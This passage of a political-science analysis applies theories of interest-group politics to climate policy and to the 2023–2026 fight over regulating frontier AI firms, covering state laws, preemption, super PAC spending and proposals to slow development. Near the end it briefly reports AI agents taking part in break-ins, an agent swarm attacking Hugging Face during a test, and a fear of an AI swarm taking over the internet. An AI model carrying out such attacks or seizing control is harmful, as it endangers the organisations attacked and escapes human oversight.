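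The theory turns Wilson's table into a sequence. On this account, fossil-fuel companies benefited from client politics until the mid-1990s, collecting subsidies that few people noticed, while environmentalists campaigned as policy entrepreneurs. Colgan and colleagues expected interest-group politics to follow as the companies felt threatened and owners of vulnerable assets organised. In 2017, for example, institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets urged the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris Agreement. Colgan and colleagues expected majoritarian politics to come next, as droughts, fires and emission limits reached more people. Wilson allowed for a policy to move between categories when people changed their beliefs about who bore a cost, although Colgan and colleagues say he did not expect such moves. The newer theory adds that the costs themselves change, partly because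 of earlier policy.

Owners of assets vulnerable to climate change have organised much less than the other side, and van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) find that they have mostly not mobilised as the theory suggests. Banks and insurers still finance fossil fuels, and some have left joint decarbonisation initiatives. Ski resorts have rarely become centres of climate activism, and highly exposed coastal states in the United States keep voting for politicians who deny climate change. Van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach say the reason is so far unclear.

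Olson's reasoning suggests part of the answer. Suppose a beach hotel expects $50 million of climate damage, and a national law would prevent 2 percent of it. The law is worth $1 million to the hotel, but a $50 million coal mine that has to close under it loses its entire value. Both owners have equally concentrated assets at risk, but only the mine owner has a concentrated stake in the law. The hotel owner might do better to lobby for a sea wall, which would protect the hotel whatever other countries emit. An insurer can raise its prices or leave the area.

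### Firms that gain from a costly rule

Even companies in the same industry can have opposite interests. Alcoa and its competitor Noranda both made aluminium, which takes a great deal of electricity, but they disagreed about the 2009 cap-and-trade bill. Kennard explains in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) that Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70 percent of its smelting, while Noranda's only smelter bought its power from a Missouri utility that relied almost entirely on coal. A price on carbon would therefore have cost Noranda far more.

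Kennard uses the term "green capital" for any advantage that makes a rule cheaper for one firm than for its rivals. In a simplified version of her model, two firms with no production costs sell the same product, and the price is $90 minus $1 for every unit sold. Without a rule, each sells 30 units at $30 and earns $900. The table shows what happens when a climate rule raises their costs and both adjust their output.

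| Extra cost per unit | Cleaner firm's profit | Dirtier firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $900 | $900 |
| $3 for the cleaner firm, $12 for the dirtier | $1,024 | $529 |
| $8 for the cleaner firm, $12 for the dirtier | $822 | $608 |

In the second row, the dirtier firm cuts its output from 30 units to 23, and the price rises to $35. The cleaner firm pays an extra $3 a unit but receives $5 more and sells two more units. In the third row, the cleaner firm still has the advantage over its rival but earns less than it would without the rule. In this two-firm market, a firm gains only if the rule costs its rival more than twice as much per unit as it costs the firm itself.

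Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity company, opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the rule hurt its main competitors, which ran older gas plants, much more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

Kennard tested the argument on lobbying over the 2009 bill. She estimated costs from the locations of firms and their competitors, and found that companies were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill if their competitors faced high costs. Share prices also support the argument. After the House vote, manufacturers lost value on average, but in many industries a minority of firms gained. Her data on campaign donations are less convincing. Executives in the same industry often gave to different parties, but they may have done so for reasons unrelated to climate.

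Unlike DuPont with CFCs, the company that gains here needs no new product to sell. Counting the firms in an industry can therefore mislead, because a carbon price that looks like a concentrated cost for ten aluminium producers may benefit two of them. Those two producers' support can be unreliable, however, since a company that backs a rule to hurt its rivals has no interest in a version that treats everyone alike.

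### Creating beneficiaries first

If climate policy fails because its opponents are organised and its beneficiaries are not, a government can try to create organised beneficiaries. In 2015 the political scientist Jonas Meckling and three colleagues argued in *Science* for supporting clean-energy industries before putting a price on carbon. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) extended the idea to established companies, which may move from opposing regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking.

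The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, was the largest American trial of this approach. It offered tax credits, most of them for about ten years, to people who bought electric cars or heat pumps and to companies that generated clean power or made batteries and solar panels. Power projects earned larger credits if they were built in areas that had depended on fossil fuels. No Republican in Congress voted for it.

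Tallies of announced factories and other large projects nevertheless put roughly 80 percent of the new investment in Republican-held House districts. Companies planned battery and car plants across Georgia, Tennessee and the Carolinas, where land was cheap and unions were weak. Supporters of the law expected local representatives to protect these projects once construction began.

*Who Governs Climate Change?* matched the companies in each House district with votes on the 2009 climate bill. Representatives were less likely to support the bill if their districts had more carbon-intensive firms, and more likely to if their districts had more clean-technology firms. Conservative representatives responded more strongly to local business than others did. The paper argues that the relationship was causal, using the shale gas boom, which changed local economies for reasons unrelated to the bill.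 These findings gave some reason to expect that putting clean-energy factories in conservative districts would build support for climate policy.

### The repeal of July 2025

Some Republicans in Congress were clearly listening to the beneficiaries of the energy credits. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal the credits prematurely. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a similar letter, and four Republican senators did the same in April.

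That summer Republicans put the repeal into a budget bill that also extended the 2017 tax cuts. The Senate passed it 51 to 50 on 1 July, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House passed it 218 to 214 two days later. Only two House Republicans voted against it, so at least 19 of the 21 who had signed the March letter voted for it. Of the four senators, only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, and he mainly objected to cuts in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

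The law treated the credits very differently:

| Tax credit | Main recipients | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Car buyers and carmakers | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Rooftop solar, heat pumps, insulation | Homeowners and installers | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar power | Power companies and developers | Projects must start construction by 4 July 2026 or operate by the end of 2027 |
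| Nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Power companies and developers | Full credit for projects that start construction by the end of 2033 |
| Making batteries and solar parts | Manufacturers | Mostly kept into the early 2030s |
| Carbon capture | Oil and industrial companies | Kept, with a higher rate for carbon dioxide used to extract oil |
| Low-carbon fuels | Biofuel producers and farmers | Extended to the end of 2029 |

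The pattern partly fits Olson's theory. Credits that went to millions of households ended first, while credits for a few manufacturers, nuclear operators and oil companies mostly survived. Wind and solar fit less well, because large developers with plenty of lobbyists lost most of their credit. Trump had campaigned against wind power for years, and Republicans associated solar panels and electric cars with Biden. Carbon capture and nuclear power had Republican supporters long before 2022, so their survival is weaker evidence of the new beneficiaries' influence.

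A comparison with an earlier bill suggests that the investment had some effect. In April 2023, House Republicans voted to repeal most of the credits, sparing only those for biofuels after members from Iowa objected. Two years later, many more credits survived. But the 2023 bill had no chance of becoming law, so members may have been less careful about what it would destroy.

The Senate's changes are more direct evidence. The House had voted to deny the credit to wind and solar projects that did not start construction within 60 days. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and the two Iowa senators, Joni Ernst and Chuck Grassley, helped extend that deadline to a year, and the Senate dropped a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects. Iowa gets more than half its electricity from wind.

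### Why the beneficiaries did not save more

The vote was on the whole budget. Without the bill, taxes would have risen for most households at the end of 2025, and repealing the energy credits saved roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years, which covered part of the cost of preventing that increase. A representative with a battery plant in his district had to weigh the plant against a tax cut for almost everyone there. The 2009 climate bill was a separate measure, so a member could more easily vote as local companies wished. The study of that vote is therefore little evidence of how members behave when their party puts an energy measure into its most important bill.

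The dissenters also had a collective action problem. With every other vote unchanged, two more Republican votes against the bill in the House, or one in the Senate, would have defeated it. Twenty-one members were far more than enough, but each could hope that someone else would risk the president's anger, and asking for a later deadline was much safer than voting no. After Tillis voted against taking up the bill, Trump threatened to back a challenger, and the next day Tillis announced that he would not run again.

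Timing mattered too, because many of the largest plants had not opened by July 2025. Residents could lose jobs they had been promised, but few had begun to depend on them. Polls before the 2024 election found that many Americans had heard little about the law, so representatives had less reason to fear that voters would connect a new plant with a tax credit.

The companies were divided too. In July 2024 Elon Musk told investors that ending the electric-car credit would hurt Tesla slightly but devastate its competitors. This is Kennard's argument in reverse, since a company can welcome the loss of a subsidy that its rivals need more. Each industry also had its own credit to defend. A biofuel producer whose credit the bill extended had little reason to oppose the bill for the sake of solar developers.

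Congress could also end the credits as easily as it had created them, because both the 2022 and 2025 laws passed under a budget procedure that lets the Senate act by simple majority. Most laws that the public or an industry has won are safer, because opponents need 60 Senate votes to repeal them. Regulations and state laws can also outlast a change of majority in Congress. Taxpayers barely notice a credit, which makes it easy to pass but also means that few of them will defend it.

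This counts against the more confident claim that investment in Republican districts would make the law safe. Supporters of that claim assumed that what benefited a district would benefit its representative, but representatives also depend on party leaders, donors and primary voters. It does not show that creating beneficiaries is a mistake, because Vormedal and Meckling's theory concerns several rounds of policymaking, and three years may be too short for a new industry to match one that has organised for a century.

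The contest continued in the agencies in July 2025, when the president ordered the Treasury to enforce the construction deadline strictly. In early August Grassley and John Curtis of Utah, who wanted time for wind and solar projects already under way, held up several Treasury nominees to influence the new rules. Two weeks later the Treasury narrowed what counts as starting construction.

### The United States, the European Union and China in 2026

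The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and the administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention. In February the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. States and environmental groups challenged the decision in court. California and the north-eastern states still have their own carbon markets.

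The European Union agreed in December 2025 to cut emissions by 90 percent from 1990 levels by 2040, and to let up to 5 percentage points of that come from credits for cuts abroad. It also postponed a carbon price on heating and road fuels, which households would notice, from 2027 to 2028. In January 2026 it began charging importers of steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. Colgan and colleagues had predicted that such charges would cause conflict over trade. The charges also protect European producers who pay for their own emissions, giving them a reason to defend the policy.

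China promised in September 2025 to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, its first target for an absolute reduction. It has also extended its national carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium. Chinese companies make more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels, and this large export industry gains when other countries cut their emissions. China still burns more than half the world's coal, and provincial governments have kept approving new coal plants.

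## The fight over regulating frontier AI firms, 2023 to 2026

The first American proposals on frontier AI applied to only a handful of companies, whereas most climate rules reach thousands. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their safety tests to the government. Few if any models were that large at the time, and reporting cost little. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress passed no law to replace it, so the main contests moved to the states.

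### State laws on frontier models

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model contributed to mass casualties or to at least $500 million of damage. The bill fits entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's table because the costs would have fallen on a few developers and the benefit, if the rules worked, would have gone to everyone.

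OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI might also have had to comply, supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

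Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. It has no audit or shutdown requirement and creates no special grounds for suing over a disaster. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while technology trade groups opposed it.

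SB 53 falls in the same cell as SB 1047, but less neatly, because each developer has much less at stake. If SB 53 cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue $10 million a year, compliance would take 0.1 percent of its revenue. Under SB 1047, a single lawsuit over a disaster could have cost the same company billions. Wilson expected policy entrepreneurs to lose support if they bargained with the companies they blamed, but Wiener got a law only after giving up the parts that the companies disliked most.

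New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

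Another Californian proposal, SB 813, was an example of client politics instead, in the form that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits by people their products injured. A few companies would have received valuable legal protection, while the people giving up part of their right to compensation could hardly have organised, because they could not have known in advance who they were. However, good certifiers might also have made the products safer.

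### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that face different rules in many states can ask Congress to override them, as some industries did when they feared a patchwork of state air-pollution laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of the same budget bill that repealed the clean-energy tax credits. Large technology companies lobbied for the ban, which would have saved each of them a good deal in compliance costs while slightly reducing protection for each state resident.

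Client politics depends on weak opposition. The proposed federal ban on state AI regulation, however, would have taken power from governors, attorneys general and state legislators, who are few, organised and protective of their authority. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, and 17 Republican governors also objected, as did child-safety groups and country musicians, who had won a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. As with the Senate's 95 to 0 vote before the Kyoto Protocol, the margin overstated how far senators agreed. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to keep the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

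President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge those laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law. No court had settled the question by the end of November 2026.

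The order may have had some effect in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act covered businesses that use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so its costs were more widely spread than those of the frontier laws. The Justice Department and xAI sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. But Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original, and local businesses had complained about it since, so he might have signed something similar without the lawsuits.

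In Connecticut, by contrast, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it. CCIA has also tried to show that federal preemption of state AI laws would help taxpayers as well as its members. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The economist also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many of these dealt with subjects such as deepfakes, so the total is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers.

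### Leading the Future and Public First

Both camps took the dispute into the 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

Andreessen Horowitz launched the Leading the Future network in August 2025, modeling it on Fairshake, a crypto-industry committee. The network sought a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million between them, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the network's receipts at $80.8 million, so these four people provided 93 percent of the money. This is close to Olson's privileged group. Preemption would benefit every AI company, but a few investors had enough at stake to pay for the campaign while most of the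 others contributed little or nothing.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, lead the network, which supports candidates from both parties who favour safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the money must not go towards elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network's lead super PAC. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) also lists several Anthropic employees among the donors, along with a Google DeepMind researcher who gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee who gave $5,000.

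The side that asks companies to be more open has funding that is itself hard to trace. Filings compiled by the publication Transformer show that about $24 million of the roughly $30 million raised by Public First's three super PACs came from the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic's condition keeps its own money out of federal campaigns, but a large gift for other work may let the nonprofit spend more of its other donations on elections.

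### The Bores primary

The two networks opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat and finished second. An early advertisement against him argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against him, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million for him.

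The side that spent almost twice as much lost, so Micah Lasher's win is poor evidence that money wins elections. It is also poor evidence that voters dislike AI regulation, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Leading the Future may have cared more about deterring other legislators than about this seat. If a super PAC can end the career of one bill's sponsor, hundreds of politicians may decide that regulating AI is not worth the trouble, even if the group spends nothing against them. The threat works only if donors keep funding it. After the primary, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's role, and he backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. The same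 month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How much each side spent

Published spending totals differ by tens of millions of dollars. After the election, NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that Public First said it had spent more than $63 million. Reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show lower totals for both sides, with Leading the Future ahead.

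| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total in press reports | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Spending for or against federal candidates, from FEC filings | About $37.6m | About $26.4m |
| Part of this spent on the Bores primary | $8.2m | $15.0m |
| Part spent on all other races | $29.4m | $11.3m |
| Candidates backed who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The second row totals what each network's committees reported spending on particular candidates. For Leading the Future, Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) lists $18.79 million for the Democratic arm, Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) lists $2.51 million for a committee that backs data centres, and Citation Needed lists $16.3 million for the Republican arm, American Mission. For Public First, Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) lists $18.49 million and its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists $7.88 million.

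Some of the gap comes from transfers between committees. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, so adding it to their spending would count the same dollars twice. Federal filings also omit some spending. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, which is a state race, and Public First Action can pay for issue advertisements without reporting them as election spending. Those advertisements may explain much of the $37 million difference between Public First's claim and its filings, but outsiders cannot check this.

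Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS 2026). That figure included nonprofits, but the main committee's return, Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X*, shows $50.3 million. In its complaint, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, the Campaign Legal Center argues that Leading the Future's two main arms each routed nearly all their payments through a single newly formed company. If so, the filings would reliably show how much the arms spent but not what they bought.

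Tech Influence Watch, a tracker, counts $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks account for about $64 million of this, so other groups probably spent the rest. One of these other groups, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, and both lost. These totals exclude state contests, where Meta alone planned to spend $65 million against legislators who support AI regulation, according to Public Citizen.

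### What the win counts measure

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of the time and Public First's 59 percent. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of races. A committee that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each had a 35 percent chance could expect about 41 winners out of 48, or 85 percent, even if its advertisements changed no votes.

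Leading the Future chose mostly safe seats in the general election. Sledge found in late October that the AI committees had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He attributes their avoidance of contested races to public anger about AI. Committees seeking access to the winners would also choose safe seats, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the industry was afraid.

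Winning candidates may not vote as their backers hope. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with $1.1 million, called for "federal guardrails" on AI after he won. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

### Exit polls and the national swing

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that 56 percent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. These are high figures for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections. But a voter can call several subjects a major factor and would often have chosen the same party without any of them. The question also combined AI with data centres, which people may dislike for different reasons.

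*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and took six governorships from Republicans. The president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm election, and a swing of that size has many causes. Many supporters of AI regulation would have won seats in Congress whatever either network did.

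Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI law, won a House seat after Public First's Democratic arm had spent about $600,000 against the Republican who held it. He could well have won without that help. Wiener won Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco, where a Democrat was certain to win. The results for Public First's own allies are a partial test of how much AI mattered. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost, so favouring safeguards seems to have given Republicans little protection from the swing against their party. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with Democrats in similar districts who did not.

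### Data centres and their neighbours

The ballot also gave cleaner evidence of public opinion, through local measures on which people could vote without choosing a party. Voters approved restrictions on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, in 40 of 41 local measures by Stan's count. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities. Residents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results do not represent the whole country, but it is still striking that only one of the 41 failed.

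Data centres can raise electricity prices, use scarce water and make constant noise. Like the motorway in Wilson's example, they put a concentrated cost on the neighbourhood. Suppose a new data centre would lower the value of each of the 50 nearest houses by $40,000, and a $100,000 campaign would raise the chance of stopping it by 50 percentage points. The campaign would be worth $20,000 to each owner, so any six of them could pay for it and come out ahead. Because they are neighbours, they can also find one another easily. People who worry that a frontier model might one day help cause a disaster each have much less reason to pay for a campaign, and they are spread out, so it is harder for them to find one another.

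When a town grants tax breaks to a data centre that few residents have heard of, that is client politics. Once the neighbours organise, it becomes interest-group politics, with landowners, builders and technology companies on the other side. Leading the Future formed a pro-data-centre committee late in the campaign, and the committee spent all of its $2.51 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's whole network spent about $5.2 million on Graham, more than on anyone except Bores, but she lost in a heavily Republican state.

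This anger gave advocates of frontier regulation many potential allies, but the two groups want different things. A town that has blocked a data centre gains nothing more from an audit of a model trained elsewhere. Some politicians have taken up both causes. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Congress has moved faster on the neighbours' complaint than on frontier regulation. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on energy permits that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.

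### The FRONTIER Act and floor preemption

The main federal bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and only those developers, to report incidents, assess risks continually and submit to independent audits. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

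In return, Section 9(b) of the July version would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have protected children, set rules for businesses that use AI and applied their general laws. The bill was therefore a bargain in which both sides gained something and gave something up, much like the treaties Wilson saw in interest-group politics.

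On 19 November, after the election, Trahan released an outline that replaces this clause with floor preemption. Suppose federal law required developers to report an incident within three days, while one state required it within one day and another within fifteen. Under the July version, the three-day deadline could apply everywhere. A floor would override the fifteen-day rule but leave the one-day rule in place. A company active in both states would still have to meet the one-day deadline in one of them and would probably find it simplest to meet it everywhere, so the strictest state would in practice set the rule.

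Under a federal floor, somebody must also decide which law is more protective. A state might demand faster reports but fewer audits than the federal law, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would compare the two laws. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

| Step | Who would pay | Who would gain | Closest cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | A few developers | The public | Entrepreneurial | Newsom vetoed it |
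| Ten-year ban on state laws, 2025 | The public and state officials | AI companies | Client, then interest-group | Senate removed it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | A few developers, lightly | The public | Entrepreneurial | Governors signed both |
| Executive Order 14365, 2025 | The public and states with AI laws | AI companies | Client, then interest-group | No court ruling yet |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers and state officials | The public and developers | Interest-group | Trahan is rewriting it |
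| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 outline | A few developers | The public | Entrepreneurial | Full text not released |

The new version may have less industry support because it keeps the duties but removes much of what companies would have received in return. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will have a House majority in January but only 56 of the 60 votes they need in the Senate, and the president could veto any bill that passes. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to the 60-vote rule after the election.

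The same rule limits the companies, which need 60 Senate votes to override state laws. If Congress does nothing, SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law. Inaction usually protects an industry from new rules, but here it preserves state rules that the industry wants to remove. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, so the number of state laws will probably grow.

### The record compared with Wilson and Stigler

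Wilson expected a new policy to need a dramatic event and an entrepreneur to make use of it. SB 1047 had a capable sponsor in Wiener, but no disaster had made the danger vivid, and most voters were not following a dispute about training costs. In 2026, AI agents took part in several break-ins at outside organisations. Members of Congress, including the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, then proposed making developers or operators liable for such attacks. California had dropped a much narrower form of liability a year earlier. The entrepreneurs also had the private motive that Wilson described, since Wiener, Bores and Rutinel all ran for Congress on the AI laws they had written.

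Leading the Future's campaign against Bores had some of the same effect as General Motors' use of detectives against Nader in 1966. Both attacks brought money and attention to the target's cause, although Bores lost while Nader became famous. In the months that followed, as voters paid more attention to AI, the largest industry network spent its money where it was least likely to cause controversy, which fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics.

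Two facts about this fight fit Wilson's theory badly. His policy entrepreneurs used free publicity to make up for a lack of money, but the advocates of regulation had tens of millions of dollars, including $40 million that Anthropic, a company the rules would bind, gave to Public First Action. The public also won its clearest victories, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, before the public attention of 2026, and both laws are fairly weak.

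Stigler would have asked which producers gain. Preemption fits his theory best, because the industry's largest donors sought a national rule that would remove stricter ones. Anthropic's support for regulation is harder to interpret. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics suspect the company of wanting rules that would benefit its business. Kennard's argument about aluminium shows how that could happen, since a developer that already tests and documents its models would pay less to comply than a rival that does not. But SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, whereas Stigler expected an industry to want barriers to entry. Compliance costs of 0.1 percent of revenue would also do little to hurt a large rival.

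A company's donations don't show whether it fears AI disasters or wants to burden its competitors, because either motive would lead it to fund the same campaign. A more useful test is whether it supports rules that would burden it as much as they burden its rivals, such as a power to suspend any developer's most advanced model. The gifts from researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI are a little easier to interpret. They have no obvious financial reason to help a rival's policy campaign, so Wilson's theory, which allows for beliefs as a motive, explains their gifts better than Stigler's does.

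The European Union regulated the same companies earlier, and scandal played a smaller part. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models began a year later. Extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Most of the companies that bear the concentrated costs are American, with fewer workers and investors in Europe to lobby for them. The exception was the French developer Mistral, and in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models. They won some concessions but did not stop the law. The act also leaves member states little room to add their own requirements, so the EU dealt with preemption and regulation in a single law. Companies kept lobbying after it passed, and in 2026 the EU postponed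 the act's separate duties on high-risk uses of AI by more than a year.

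## What the theories imply for a few frontier AI firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms that build frontier AI systems. Olson would have expected such a small group to lobby effectively, and its members did organise over state laws and the 2026 elections, though not all on the same side. In 2026 some of them began to discuss slowing down their own work, which his theory suggests is much harder than lobbying. None of the older theorists wrote about AI firms, so most applications of their theories here are inferences, and the dollar figures in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

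### One firm deciding to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

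Suppose a firm can delay its next model by a year at a cost of $10 billion, of which $8 billion comes from losing customers to rivals and $2 billion from postponing sales. The delay lowers the chance of a $4 trillion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $40 billion to the world. The ratio of cost to value (C/V) is 0.25, so by Olson's condition the firm will act alone only if its share of the benefit (F) is more than a quarter. If the disaster would cost the firm $80 billion, its share is 2 percent. It would gain $0.8 billion from the delay and lose $10 billion, so it doesn't delay, although the world would be at least $30 billion better off if it did.

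A law that made the firm pay for the damage would raise the share it bears, but a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion. That is a quarter of the damage, so even with full liability the firm would only break even.

Anthropic's unilateral offer fits this arithmetic. Amodei proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access to each company, limiting the pace of progress by agreement among firms in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic, that minimum averages $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of the $65 billion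 in annualised revenue it had reportedly reached by August.

Firms have sometimes slowed down alone, however. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July attack. Olson's condition can account for this, because the pause cost little and OpenAI had more to lose than anyone else from a second attack by its own agents. But nobody can measure F in advance, so almost any pause can be made to fit the condition afterwards. The condition also leaves out conviction. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. They had little to gain financially from signing.

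### Agreeing to slow down together

If five such firms all keep an agreement to delay, customers cannot leave for a rival, so the delay costs each firm only $2 billion. Each firm gets $4 billion of safety from the five delays, which leaves it $2 billion ahead. But a firm that secretly carries on still gets $3.2 billion of safety from the other four and can take their customers. Each firm therefore needs to know what the others are doing, which is why Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

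Critical mass theory suggests that a visible first contribution can draw in others. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day he published it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the pledge on evaluators. But firms can endorse a slowdown without giving anything up, and the agreements that followed covered inspection, not the pace of development.

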